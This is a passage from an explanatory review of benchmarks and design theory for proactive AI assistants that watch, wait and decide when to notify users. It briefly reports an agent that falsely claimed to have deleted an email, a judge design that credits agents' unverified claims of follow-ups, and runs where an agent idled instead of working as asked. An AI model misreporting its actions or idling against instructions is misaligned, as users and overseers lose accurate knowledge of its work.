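Kimi K2.5 completed more of the checklist than Gemini 3.1 Pro but was much less proactive. It could do the work once the user had explicitly asked for it. Seed2.0 Pro was more proactive than Kimi but completed less of the checklist.

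The top three are too close to rank with confidence. GPT-5.4 has the highest proactivity score, but its users had to state more of their requirements than Claude's or Qwen's users did. The two measures can rank models differently because the proactivity score weights each task equally, while the last column pools the requirements from all tasks. The pharmacist's tasks, which were easiest for the models, contain 195 of the 524 requirements.

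Targeted questions accounted for only 8 to 12 per cent of the requirements, so models mostly either guessed correctly or waited for the user to speak. Oh and colleagues exclude clarifying questions from their definition of proactivity, so they would presumably count only the requirements that models met without asking. That share ranged from 44 per cent for Gemini to 63 per cent for Qwen.

The gap between completeness and proactivity scores was widest in tasks that involved handing over legal work, where agents averaged 84 per cent for completeness and 38 per cent for proactivity. They could usually draft the document but often failed to notice missing papers, obstacles or follow-up work. An assistant that can't identify follow-up work is unlikely to arrange to come back to it.

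Zhang and colleagues reran 30 tasks that depended on earlier ones, this time without the history from those sessions. Average proactivity across three models fell by 9.5 points, while completeness fell by only 2.5. GPT-5.4's proactivity fell the most, from 78.5 to 64.9. This suggests that an assistant started in a fresh session, as in the cheaper heartbeat design, would show less initiative because it lacks context, even if it could still do the work.

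Many of the hidden requirements concern how to carry out the user's request, such as which format to use or which details to include. Meeting them takes attention and memory, but less initiative than starting a new task. Some sessions begin with an automatic signal instead of a message. In one, the agent receives a feed of 49 research papers and must infer that the user wants those about OpenClaw. Claude Opus 4.6 chose papers on the user's other interests until the user told it what to look for.

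The harness can also prompt the behaviour that π-Bench is meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by running all nine models in the same harness. By contrast, ReMe's *π-Bench Evaluation Suite*, which connects an agent with long-term memory to the test, adds a "HIDDEN-NEEDS protocol" and the user's profile to the agent's instructions. It also searches the agent's memory automatically whenever the user writes. If an agent scores well in this set-up, the score is partly due to the instructions.

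### Tracking events and staying silent

ProEvent comes closer to continuous assistance. The agent reads a simulated user's chats and keeps a timetable of upcoming events. For example, it should add a hike when the user and a friend agree on one, move it if they choose another day, and delete it if the user drops out. Li and colleagues generated 1,249 chats for the test, including off-topic conversation and plans that fall through.

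GPT-5.1 produced a completely correct timetable in 26.7 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 27.2 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for people. This standard is demanding because each event has several details that all have to be right. GPT-5.1 got 57.3 per cent of individual events right.

Models acted too often. When the timetable needed no change, GPT-5.1 changed it 24 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so 96.5 per cent of the time, while the human participants never did. At GPT-5.1's error rate, an assistant that ran 48 heartbeats in a day when nothing needed doing would act needlessly about 12 times.

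A larger model can have a higher false detection rate. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 had a rate of 97 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter version.

Instructions made a large difference to DeepSeek-V3.2. Encouraging it to be more proactive cut its missed need rate from 21.9 to 1.4 per cent, but its false detection rate stayed at about 97 per cent. Telling it to consider first whether any response was necessary cut false detections to 26.5 per cent according to the paper's results table, or 40.8 per cent according to its text. The missed need rate also fell, from 21.9 to 8.5 per cent, so reducing false detections didn't require missing more needs.

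Some failures occurred because the model did not recognise that an ordinary remark called for action. In one chat the user said to "invite the same people", and GPT-5.1 did not update the participants. Li and colleagues retested a set of such failures with a reminder to update the timetable, and GPT-5.1's recall, the share of necessary changes that it made, rose from 56 to 88 per cent. The model could make most of these changes but often needed a reminder.

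Models also made mistakes about whose timetable they were keeping. When a user called Jerry said he would no longer attend an event, models often removed his name from the list of participants but left the event in his timetable. An assistant that made this mistake could keep reminding Jerry about an event he no longer planned to attend.

When real needs are rare, an assistant's unnecessary actions can outnumber its useful ones. *Proactive Memory for Event-Driven LLM Agents* (2026) introduces ProactiveStream, a test based on existing records of people's physical activity, home sensor readings and work on GitHub. In the home data, 1,624 events contain 190 occasions for help, such as a gentle check-in. If an agent noticed all 190 but also acted on 24 per cent of the other events, it would act unnecessarily about 344 times, and nearly two-thirds of its interruptions would be unwanted.

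*ProAgentBench* (2026) also uses real behaviour, with more than 28,000 events from over 500 hours of volunteers' computer use. It tests whether an agent can predict when someone needs help and what help to offer. The researchers found that training on real data and long-term memory were both important for performance. They also warn that their volunteers came from only certain professions, regions and languages, and that removing private material may have excluded some kinds of work.

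*ProactBench* (2026) looks at initiative within a conversation. It criticises earlier tests for ignoring what happens after a user signals that a task is complete. The visa example is similar, because the user has an answer but still needs an appointment. The paper also describes the Proactive Agent Research Environment, which has 143 tasks in simulated apps that retain changes between steps, so an agent must account for what it has already done.

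### Language models as judges

Open-ended help is hard to score automatically, so many of these tests use a language model as the judge. Pasternak and colleagues compared their judge with two people on 100 of GPT-4.1's answers. The judge agreed with the human judgments 81 per cent of the time, and the two people agreed with each other 85 per cent of the time. That is good enough to tell strong models from weak ones, but not to rank models whose scores differ by only one or two points.

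In π-Bench, GPT-5.4 plays the user, judges the agents and has the highest proactivity score. To check its judgments, Zhang and colleagues had three human experts and three models review 120 task records. The experts disagreed with 1.5 per cent of its decisions about hidden requirements and 2.7 per cent of its checklist decisions. These figures are reassuring, but as averages across all the agents they can't rule out a small bias towards GPT-5.4, which leads Claude Opus 4.6 by only 1.5 points. The review also doesn't show whether real users would respond as the simulated ones did.

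The judge's instructions have a more serious weakness. When deciding whether an agent has met a hidden requirement, the judge must "fully trust the assistant's wording" and not check its factual accuracy beyond the material provided. An agent could therefore get credit for saying it had arranged a follow-up when it had not. Ash, an agent that Shapira and colleagues studied, made a similar false claim about deleting an email. The checklist provides some protection because code checks the records of certain tool calls.

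An agent's proactivity and completeness scores can differ widely on the same task. In one case, the pharmacist asked Kimi K2.5 to send an email booking a laboratory instrument. The agent reported that it had no Gmail tools, so it drafted the message and asked how to send it. The judge gave it credit for details in the draft and for the question, and it scored 43 per cent for proactivity. It never sent the email and scored 11 per cent for completeness.

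ProEvent depends less on a model's judgment because it compares most of the agent's entries with a known timetable. Li and colleagues use a language model only to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same place, and its answers matched people's in all 100 cases they checked. But this method works only when researchers can specify the correct answer in advance, which is difficult if an assistant can help in many reasonable ways.

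### Older scores and newer models

The 40 per cent result from PROBE is for models from 2025. π-Bench tested newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. A proactivity score of 67 on π-Bench doesn't show an improvement over 40 on PROBE, because the tasks and scoring are different. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues' project page listed the same nine models as their paper.

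Today's models would probably beat the older scores on PROBE, which depends heavily on reading long documents accurately. It's less certain that they would be better at staying silent, because ProEvent's results varied a lot with the instructions and model size helped little. The published figures are therefore a better guide to the kinds of mistakes models make than to how often current assistants make them.

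### How far the tests are from the visa example

The first two decisions in the visa example are recognising a continuing need and arranging to check again. The table shows how far the four tests with the clearest designs cover these decisions.

| Test | Where the need is hidden | Can the agent create a schedule? | Is recurrence scored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProactiveBench | The user's recent activity | No: it proposes a task or does nothing | No |
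| PROBE | Emails, calendar entries and documents | No: it chooses one action from a list | No |
| ProEvent | Chats | No: the test decides when it runs | No |
| π-Bench | Requests, files and earlier sessions | Yes: it has a tool for reminders and recurring tasks | Not separately |

In ProEvent, one person suggests holding "our Monthly Book Club Meeting" on Friday. A thoughtful assistant might add this month's meeting and offer to schedule the later ones. But the timetable records only an event's time, place, participants and description, so an agent that recognised the monthly pattern would get no credit for it.

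π-Bench gives agents a suitable tool, but its scoring doesn't wait to see whether a scheduled job runs and does what it should. One task for the law trainee even requires the agent to create a temporary reminder board and delete it before replying. The checklist covers what the reminders say, including a check of some papers at 10.45, although the agent removes them before they could be of use.

The other tests don't fill this gap. ProAgentBench scores the timing and content of help, so an agent could do well by stepping in at the right moment each time without ever arranging to come back. ProactBench covers only what happens within a conversation, but the visa assistant has to act after the conversation ends. SentinelBench, which the next section covers, tests how well agents watch for changes.

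The visa user also asks only one question, and the assistant has to judge from that alone whether the need will continue. Assistants have more evidence in PROBE, where the documents contain signs of the bottleneck, and in π-Bench, where the missing preference often appears in an earlier session. To test whether an assistant can recognize a continuing need from one question, researchers would need pairs of similar requests, one calling for repeated checks and the other for a single answer. They would also have to let the agent create its own schedule and run the test long enough to see whether it checked again.

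## How well do agents watch and wait?

After recognising that a need will continue, an agent must keep watching until something changes, perhaps for days. Researchers can test this skill separately from initiative by telling the agent what to watch for. Even then, agents often check too frequently, stop too soon or misjudge how much time has passed.

Most agents run in a loop built on the assumption that every step makes progress. If a booking page shows no visa slots, such an agent may reload the page, try another site, or report that there are none and stop, but none of these actions makes a slot appear. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers tend to assume an agent's own actions cause every change that matters.

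Frequent checking also makes compaction happen sooner, because each look at a page adds to the model's context. Suppose the user wants to hear when a fare falls by 10 per cent. If the compacted summary omits the starting fare, the agent can no longer tell whether the fare has fallen far enough.

### SentinelStep

In October 2025, Microsoft Research's *Tell me when* introduced SentinelStep, a monitoring step for its experimental agent system Magentic-UI. The step has three parts: actions that collect information, a condition that ends the watch, and a polling interval (the time between checks). Magentic-UI proposes all three based on the user's request, and the user can adjust them before the run starts.

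At each check, an agent carries out the actions and a coordinating program, the orchestrator, judges whether the condition holds. If it doesn't, the orchestrator sets the time of the next check and returns the agent to its saved state from the end of the first check. This keeps the context from growing and should also preserve the starting value. The system guesses the first interval based on the task, since email changes more often than quarterly earnings, then adjusts it as it observes what happens.

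SentinelStep raised the success rate from 5.6 to 33.3 per cent in tests where the agent had to wait an hour, and from 5.6 to 38.9 per cent at two hours, but most of these long tasks still failed. It made little difference on tasks of a minute or less. The sample may have been small, since the percentages would fit 1, 6 and 7 successes out of 18.

### SentinelBench's simulated websites

Real events are hard to use in a test because they happen only once. Microsoft researchers therefore built SentinelBench, a set of ten simulated web applications, including an email client, a calendar, a stock-trading site and a music service. Emails arrive and prices move according to a script, whatever the agent does. An early version had 28 scenarios, and the 2026 release has 100 tasks.

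In a passive task, the agent only has to watch for an event and then tell the user. In an active task, it must also do something, such as open messages to look for an attachment. An absolute condition names a fixed target, while a relative condition depends on the starting value. In a no-operation task, the event never happens, so the agent should still be watching at the end.

| | Absolute condition | Relative condition |
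|---|---|---|
| Passive | 18 tasks, such as reporting when a share reaches $520 | 20 tasks, such as reporting when three more emails reach the junk folder |
| Active | 23 tasks, such as liking a new song whose lyrics mention "subway" | 19 tasks, such as buying three shares if the price drops more than 10 per cent |
| No-operation | 20 tasks of both kinds, such as reporting an email that never arrives | |

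Each task lasts up to ten minutes, plus a 30-second grace period, and the event occurs at a random time. The agent notifies the user that it has finished by opening a contact form, which ends the simulation. It passes a passive task if it opens the form at any time after the event, and a no-operation task if it never opens the form. For active tasks, SentinelBench queries the application's database to check, for example, whether the right song has been liked, so an agent can't earn credit just by claiming to have acted, as it might in π-Bench.

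Every prompt in SentinelBench told the agent to monitor something, so the benchmark measures how well agents monitor when asked, not whether they would think to do it unprompted.

### Two tools for waiting

Maldaner and colleagues gave the same browser agent one of two waiting tools. With the first, `sleep`, the model chooses a number of seconds and the harness pauses for that long. The model then looks at the page again, which lengthens its history, and decides whether to sleep again, act or report.

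The second tool, `wait_for`, takes a condition in ordinary language and a maximum waiting time, such as "a new email to arrive" and 300 seconds. It then works as follows:

1. The tool saves the text of the page as a baseline.
2. Once a second, it reads the page again and uses ordinary code to find what differs from the baseline.
3. It discards any changes that the model has already judged.
4. If new changes remain, it asks the model whether they meet the condition. It waits at least 10 seconds between such questions at first, and up to a minute on a busy page.
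5. It reloads the page after three minutes, then after six more, and then every eight, in case the page doesn't update by itself.
6. If the model answers yes, the tool returns control to the agent. If time runs out, it reloads the page, asks the model about all the changes since the baseline, and returns the answer.

`wait_for` makes no model calls while nothing changes. It works like the script-and-model hybrid described earlier for the visa check, except that the agent stays inside a single tool call while it waits.

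### Early surrender and the cost of checking

The researchers tested three models with each tool: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on a low reasoning setting, its older GPT-4o, and Qwen 3.5:9B, a small model they ran on their own machine. The table shows the percentage of each kind of task that the models passed.

| Kind of task | GPT-5.4, `wait_for` | GPT-5.4, `sleep` | GPT-4o, `wait_for` | GPT-4o, `sleep` | Qwen, `wait_for` | Qwen, `sleep` |
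|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 tasks | 75 | 68 | 48 | 46 | 48 | 49 |
| Passive | 92 | 76 | 63 | 53 | 50 | 39 |
| Active | 50 | 60 | 12 | 14 | 24 | 36 |
| No-operation | 95 | 70 | 95 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Absolute condition | 64 | 64 | 50 | 33 | 45 | 48 |
| Relative condition | 77 | 72 | 23 | 33 | 28 | 28 |

GPT-5.4 passed only 14 of the 20 no-operation tasks with `sleep`, compared with 19 with `wait_for`. In the logs, it sometimes gave up even though it recognised that the event had not happened. In one case, the user had asked to be told when a certain colleague mentioned them in a chat. GPT-5.4 used the contact form to report that it had found no such chat, which would have been a good answer if the user had asked about the present.

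The weaker models did better on no-operation tasks, but an agent can pass such a task by never reporting anything. These tasks account for 20 of GPT-4o's 46 passes with `sleep`.

GPT-5.4 passed 25 of 42 active tasks with `sleep` and 21 with `wait_for`. One likely reason is that `wait_for` watches a single page, while the evidence in an active task may be inside a message or job listing that the agent has to open. GPT-5.4 had no particular trouble with relative conditions, but GPT-4o passed 23 per cent of them with `wait_for`, compared with 50 per cent of the absolute ones, even though the tool keeps a baseline.

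The tools differed far more in cost than in pass rates. Agents with the `sleep` tool often slept for only 5 to 10 seconds at a time, or not at all. Maldaner and colleagues also retested GPT-5.4 with the simulation slowed to a quarter of its speed, so that tasks could take up to 40 minutes.

| GPT-5.4 | `wait_for`, 10 minutes | `sleep`, 10 minutes | `wait_for`, 40 minutes | `sleep`, 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
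| Tasks passed out of 100 | 75 | 68 | 69 | 56 |
| Median cost per task | $0.23 | $1.17 | $0.48 | $4.65 |
| Median reaction time | 51.7 s | 42.3 s | 54.8 s | 38.9 s |

At 40 minutes, `sleep` cost nearly ten times as much, with one task costing $31.15. It also passed 13 fewer tasks, mostly because the agent gave up before the event. The extra checking made the agent about 16 seconds faster when it succeeded, which would rarely be worth four dollars to someone waiting for a visa appointment.

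Chance could explain part of the gap of seven passes in 100, but a fivefold difference in cost is much harder to explain by chance. The same team designed the test and the winning tool, though the test's code is public, so anyone can rerun it. The event times are artificial, and most conditions stay true once met, whereas a visa slot may vanish within minutes, so an agent that reacts late can fail completely. The researchers have left such short-lived events for future versions of the test.

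### Why the cost of polling grows

The cost of repeated checking, or polling, depends heavily on what the harness sends each time. Let *b* be the number of tokens in the fixed instructions and tool descriptions, and *s* the number in one snapshot of the page. If the harness resends every earlier snapshot, the first check uses *b* + *s* input tokens, the second *b* + 2*s*, and check number *i* uses *b* + *is*. The total for *n* checks is:

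*nb* + *s*(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *nb* + *sn*(*n* + 1)/2

With *b* = 5,000, *s* = 1,000 and *n* = 40, the total is 200,000 + 820,000, or 1.02 million tokens. If each check starts with a fresh context, the total falls to *n*(*b* + *s*), or 240,000 tokens.

The gap widens as the watch continues, because the total for a growing history contains *n*² and the total for fresh contexts contains only *n*. The visa schedule in the earlier example runs 16 times a day, or 480 times in 30 days. With fresh contexts, it would use 2.88 million tokens and cost $14.40 at the assumed price of $5 per million. With a growing history, it would use about 118 million tokens and cost $589, if the whole history could fit in the model's context.

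Caching can lower the bill, but it doesn't reduce the number of tokens. Suppose the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for any text it processed in the previous check. Of the 1.02 million tokens in the 40-check example, only 45,000 are new, so the bill is the same as for 142,500 tokens at full price. The bill for the fresh-context version also falls, to the equivalent of 64,500 tokens, because its instructions repeat. Providers keep cached text for a limited time, so an agent that checks every 30 seconds is more likely to get the discount than one that checks every hour. Even with the discount, the cached part of the bill grows with *n*².

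Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026), in *The Agent Board*, found much the same growth in a simulation. An agent had to wait for a remote job to finish and then report a code the job returned. In the polling versions, the agent checked the job every 15 simulated minutes. The table gives the average number of tokens per task.

| Way of waiting | 1 hour | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polling with the full history | 925 | 41,273 | 152,025 |
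| Polling with only the current status | 626 | 5,993 | 11,881 |
| A script that calls the agent when the job ends | 204 | 205 | 212 |
| The Agent Board | 922 | 897 | 923 |

Doubling the wait from 12 to 24 hours multiplied the cost of polling with full history by 3.7, close to the factor of four expected if the cost grew with the square of the wait. Without the history, the cost only doubled.

The Agent Board is a product of Corvic AI, where all three researchers work. An agent writes a note on a shared board saying what it is waiting for, then ends its turn. When something finishes, a second model reads the notes and wakes the agent that was waiting for it. The researchers point out that the plain script cost less than a quarter as much. But the script needs a condition that code can test, while the second model can read one written in ordinary language.

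In a separate test, that model never woke an agent for the wrong event, but it missed 9 of 250 events it should have matched. A simple keyword matcher missed 132. Each miss could leave an agent waiting forever. Both tests used one small model on easy tasks.

Hunt and colleagues also tried having the agent wait within a single tool call, as `wait_for` does. They assumed that such a call would time out after an hour, so it failed on every job longer than that. A real harness may allow more or less time, but for a two-day wait it would be safer to end the turn and schedule a wake-up.

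### Choosing when to check

Even if each check uses fewer resources, an agent still has to decide how often to check. If it checks every *p* minutes, it notices a lasting change *p*/2 minutes late on average. If a slot stays open for only *d* minutes, and *d* is less than *p*, the agent has a *d*/*p* chance of catching it. An hourly check would catch a slot that is open for 35 minutes about 58 per cent of the time.

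Agents on simple schedules often check at a fixed interval, more often near an expected time, or less often after several checks find no change. Each of these schedules can go wrong. For example, checks grouped around an expected release date will miss slots that appear early, and an agent that has started checking less often after a fortnight without changes may be slow to notice the first new slot.

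Di, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Check External State?*, trained a small statistical model to choose when an agent checks, given many things to watch and a limited number of checks. They used hindsight to find the best times to check in recorded weeks of simulated events, and the model learned to imitate those choices using only what an agent would know beforehand. It matched the results of the best simple schedule with 16 to 33 per cent fewer checks. This planning helped when checks were scarce, but when there were enough to meet demand, it was sufficient to judge whether a check would be useful at that moment.

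A model can also write a condition that takes little compute to check, then let code watch for it. *HiMe* (2026) tests this approach on data from wearable health devices, into which the researchers inserted anomalies. The approach used 49 to 121 times fewer tokens than running the full analysis on a fixed schedule. With it, Qwen3-8B found more of the anomalies (89 per cent, up from 69), but Gemma-4-26B found fewer (43 per cent, down from 57). These detection rates may overstate how well the approach works, because they measure detection only where the condition activated.

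The same idea can work on a scale of seconds. Agents that operate a computer through its screen commonly pause for a fixed time after each action. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes a watcher that wakes the agent when the screen stops changing. The watcher can also interrupt the agent's reasoning if an error message or new dialog appears.

### Do models know how much time has passed?

A scheduler keeps time between turns, but the model must still judge whether its information is out of date. It has no internal clock, so it can only infer the time from text in its context or get it from a tool. If a user asks about visa slots a second time, a sensible assistant would check again after two days, but perhaps not after ten seconds.

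Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested this with 1,864 conversations in which the agent had already looked something up. Each ended with a question that the agent could answer from the earlier result or by calling a tool again. They made three versions of each conversation with different time gaps, asked people which response they preferred, and kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference.

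For each of 18 models, they then averaged how often it called the tool when people wanted it to and how often it refrained when people didn't. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Without timestamps, the best model scored just over 55 per cent, and with a timestamp on every message, none exceeded 65 per cent. Timestamps led most models to call the tool more often, whether or not people wanted them to.

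Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, so they may have been using the number of messages to judge how much time had passed. That would mislead an assistant when a user returns to a two-message conversation after a week. A general reminder about elapsed time hardly helped. Detailed rules with examples helped a few reasoning models, and training on examples of people's preferences greatly improved the small open models that the researchers tried.

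Some tasks also require an agent to act at the right moment. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a test from Meta, simulates a smartphone on which time keeps passing while the model thinks. In one task, the agent must ask colleagues who is ordering a cab, wait three minutes, and order one itself if nobody replies. Claude 4 Sonnet with extended thinking did best on these timing tasks, passing 8.5 per cent. GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting had the best overall score, 42.1 per cent, but passed none of the timing tasks.

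Slow reasoning explains much of this failure. When Froger and colleagues stopped the simulated clock while the model was thinking, GPT-5's score on the time tasks rose from zero to 34.4 per cent. With the clock running, GPT-5 did better the less it reasoned, and it passed 5.2 per cent of the tasks on its minimal reasoning setting. Speed was not the only problem, because it still failed about two-thirds of the tasks when thinking took no time. Some tasks need several actions at almost the same moment, which the test's harness can't fully support because it runs the model one step at a time.

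*LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) offers a possible remedy, a harness that lets a model take in new events while it is still reasoning. The researchers tested it on system monitoring, video and games without training the models further, and found this ability promising but not yet reliable.

Models are also poor at judging how long their own work takes. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that models overestimated the duration of their tasks by four to seven times, often predicting minutes for work that took seconds. The estimates they made after finishing could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

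Newer models differ widely in how well they keep to a requested time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, told agents to keep working on a task for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5 per cent of the requested time in 63 per cent of runs, compared with 39 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. When asked to work 16 times longer on the same task, Astra worked about 12 times longer and Fable less than twice as long. Swapping the two companies' harnesses left most of the gap between Astra and Fable in place.

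Agents that tracked time well didn't always keep working. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers reviewed, the agent appeared to finish and then slept until its time was up, even though the user had asked it to keep working. Sleeping would be sensible in a monitoring task if the agent woke to check.

All these agents could look up the time while they worked. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed the time cues from records of finished runs and asked Sol and Astra how long the work had taken, Sol's typical error became five times as large, and Astra's two and a half times as large. So an agent that resumes a watch from a summary without dates may badly misjudge how long it has been waiting.

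## How can an assistant choose when and through which channel to report?

Once an agent finds the change it was watching for, it has to decide whether the news is worth an interruption and how to send it. Researchers worked out much of the theory before language models existed, by assigning values to useful help and needless disturbance. The calculation is simple, but an assistant has to estimate its inputs.

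### Horvitz's threshold for acting

LookOut, Horvitz's email assistant, treated each offer of help as a bet. Let *p* be its estimate of the probability that the user wanted an appointment. Each of the four possible outcomes has a utility, a number that expresses how good the outcome is for the user:

| | User wants help | User doesn't want help |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant acts | *u*(act, wanted) | *u*(act, unwanted) |
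| Assistant waits | *u*(wait, wanted) | *u*(wait, unwanted) |

The expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by how likely they are:

- Acting: *p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, unwanted)
- Waiting: *p* × *u*(wait, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(wait, unwanted)

Only the differences between acting and waiting matter. Let *B* be the benefit of acting when the user wants help, or *u*(act, wanted) − *u*(wait, wanted). Let *C* be the cost of acting when they don't, or *u*(wait, unwanted) − *u*(act, unwanted). Acting then has the higher expected utility when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

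*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose the visa assistant finds a slot on a day when the user may be travelling. A text brings 10 units of benefit if the user can take the slot. A needless text in the afternoon does 2 units of harm, so the assistant should text if *p*, the probability that the user can take the slot, exceeds 2/12, or about 0.17. At 3 a.m., a needless text might wake the user and do 30 units of harm. The threshold rises to 30/40, or 0.75, so the assistant needs much better evidence that the user can take the slot.

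Horvitz described how the threshold for acting changes with circumstances. It rises when the user is concentrating deeply on another task, because an unwanted action is then more disruptive. It falls when the screen is larger, because an unwanted calendar window covers less of the user's work. It also falls when the user is in a hurry, because they lose more if the assistant fails to help.

How well the rule works depends on how accurate the estimate of *p* is. LookOut estimated *p* with a text classifier. Horvitz's team first trained it on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling, and it kept learning from what the user did. A language model can also output a probability, but users may not want help in 70 per cent of the cases it rates at 0.7.

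An assistant need not calculate utilities each time, because a designer or user can set the threshold directly, as Horvitz pointed out. Setting it implies a judgment about how bad a needless message is compared with a missed opportunity. Someone who tells an assistant to write only when it is at least 90 per cent sure is treating a needless message as nine times as bad.

### Asking first

Horvitz added a third choice, asking the user. An unwanted question usually does less harm than an unwanted action. But when the user wants help, a question is worth less than immediate action, because they have to stop and answer it. The assistant therefore asks when the likelihood that the user wants help passes one threshold, and acts without asking when it passes a higher one.

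Suppose the visa assistant could book the slot itself. Booking has a value of 10 if the user wants the slot and −30 if they don't, because the fee is non-refundable. Asking first has a value of 8 if the user wants the slot and −1 if they don't. The assistant should then do nothing if *p*, the probability that the user wants the slot, is below 0.11, ask if it is between 0.11 and 0.94, and book if it is above 0.94. If the user could cancel easily, so that an unwanted booking had a value of −2, the assistant should book if *p* is above 0.33.

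Asking can also be the wrong choice at every probability. If the user is asleep and someone else will probably take the slot before the user replies, a question might be worth only 4. If the booking is easy to cancel, the assistant should then book when *p* is above 0.17 and otherwise leave the slot alone.

LookOut limited the harm from a bad guess in several ways. If the user ignored its question, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared after a wait that depended on how likely they were to want help. If it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week. It also delayed its offers until the user had probably finished reading. This delay was based on a study in which people spent longer on long messages before they wanted to schedule anything.

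### The cost of each channel

Email, a notification and a phone call can all carry the same news, but they reach the user at different times and disturb them to different degrees. A simple way to compare channels is to add the two costs:

total cost = (cost of delay per hour × hours until the user sees the message) + cost of interruption

The table applies this to a newly opened visa slot, with illustrative numbers.

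| Channel | Hours until seen | Interruption cost | Total if delay costs 1 an hour | Total if delay costs 20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 80.5 |
| Notification | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 12 |
| Phone call | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If the trip is months away and slots are plentiful, the penalty for an hour's delay might be 1, and a notification is best. If the user flies next week and slots are scarce, the penalty might be 20, and the assistant should call. With these numbers, email is best when the penalty is below about 0.43 an hour, a call is best when it is above 12, and a notification is best in between. The assistant could therefore misjudge the urgency quite badly and still choose the right channel.

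The loss from a delayed report often doesn't grow at a constant hourly rate. If someone else takes the slot after 35 minutes, the user loses everything at that moment. An email that they read four hours later is then useless, however little it disturbs them.

### The Notification Platform

*Models of Attention in Computing and Communication* (Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues, 2003) describes the Notification Platform, an experimental Microsoft Research system that made such comparisons automatically. For each incoming email, instant message, news item or stock price update, it decided whether to alert the user, on which device and in what form. On a desktop computer, it could show a thumbnail or a full-sized alert, with a soft chime, a louder sound or no sound.

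The system first estimated what the user was doing from their calendar, their activity on each device, sounds in the room and a camera that tracked their head position. A model used this data to calculate probabilities for about 15 states of attention, such as "high-focus solo activity" or a conversation in the office. The user's profile contained ratings of how disruptive each form of alert would be in each state, and the user could adjust the default ratings with sliders.

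It then evaluated every combination of device and alert:

1. It estimated how much more the message would be worth now than when the user would otherwise see it.
2. It reduced this value if the device would convey less of the message, as a small screen might.
3. It allowed for the chance that the alert would not reach the user.
4. It subtracted the cost of disruption.

The system chose the combination with the highest net value in dollars. In one example, the user was probably concentrating alone, and two instant messages were worth delivering. The system chose a large visual alert with a sound on the desktop computer. For the other messages, every possible alert would have cost more than it was worth.

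The best channel can depend on the chance of reaching the user. Suppose each hour of delay does 20 units of harm, and the visa user will otherwise find the news by email after four hours. A call that the user is certain to answer prevents 80 units of harm but does 8 itself, for a net value of 72. A notification prevents 70 and does 2, for a net value of 68. If the user answers only three calls in ten, the call's value falls to 24 − 8, or 16. Assuming the user is sure to see the notification, the call is better only if the chance of an answer is above 95 per cent.

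An earlier Microsoft system, Priorities, made a simpler choice. It predicted how urgent each email was and how long the user would be away from their desk, and according to *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication*, it texted the most urgent ones to their mobile phone. OpenAI's dots also choose how to reach their users, which is much the same problem with more kinds of message. But an assistant that works through chat and text may have far less information about what the user is doing than a system with a camera and microphone in their office.

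### Holding a message for a free moment

An assistant can also choose a disruptive channel but wait before using it. Under bounded deferral, the system holds a message until the user is free or a deadline passes, whichever comes first. This approach depends on most busy periods being short.

Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, checked this with data from colleagues. A telephone system recorded when 113 people were busy, according to rules each person had set about which program they were using and whether anyone was talking in their office. Between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. over three working days, the researchers collected 4,803 busy periods, which averaged 43 seconds and mostly ended within a minute or two.

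An alert is more likely to arrive during a long busy period than a short one, so the average wait for a free moment would be a little longer, at about 53 seconds. Busy periods also differ between people, averaging 21 seconds for a program manager and 202 seconds for a software developer in a smaller study based on video of the two at work.

To find the best deadline, Achloptas and Horvitz calculated the expected cost of each possible one. Let *c* be the cost of interrupting a busy user, *f*(*t*) the cost of delivering the message after a delay of *t*, and *g*(*t*) the chance that the user is still busy by then. A deadline of *t* has an expected cost of:

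*W*(*t*) = [*c* + *f*(*t*)] × *g*(*t*) + ∫₀ᵗ −*g*′(*s*) *f*(*s*) *ds*

The term before the integral accounts for both the delay and the interruption when the user stays busy until the deadline. The integral accounts for only the delay when the user becomes free sooner.

If a busy user has the same chance of becoming free at every moment, the assistant should keep waiting as long as *f*′(*t*) is less than *λc*. Here *λ* is the rate at which the user becomes free, which equals 1 divided by the average length of a busy period. Waiting a little longer adds harm from delay at the rate *f*′(*t*), but the chance of avoiding the interruption is worth *λc* per unit of time.

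If a phone call costs 8 and busy periods average 43 seconds, *λc* is about 670 an hour. Delaying news of an urgent visa slot costs only 20 an hour, so the assistant should wait until the user is free. If the user is in meetings that average three hours, *λc* falls to about 2.7 an hour. The assistant should then call at once about the visa slot, but hold news whose delay costs only 1 an hour.

If each hour of delay does the same harm, the best choice is always either to interrupt immediately or to wait until the user is free. A deadline for interrupting helps when the harm from delay grows slowly at first and then steeply. For example, if visa slots usually last at least 20 minutes and rarely more than 40, the assistant could wait while the slot is fairly safe and interrupt just before the risk of losing it climbs.

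The data come from people at their desks during office hours, so they are weak evidence about someone who is driving, asleep or on a flight. An assistant also has to determine when a busy period has ended. The telephone system could detect this from the user's computer, but an agent that communicates by text may have to estimate it from a calendar.

### What the sum leaves out

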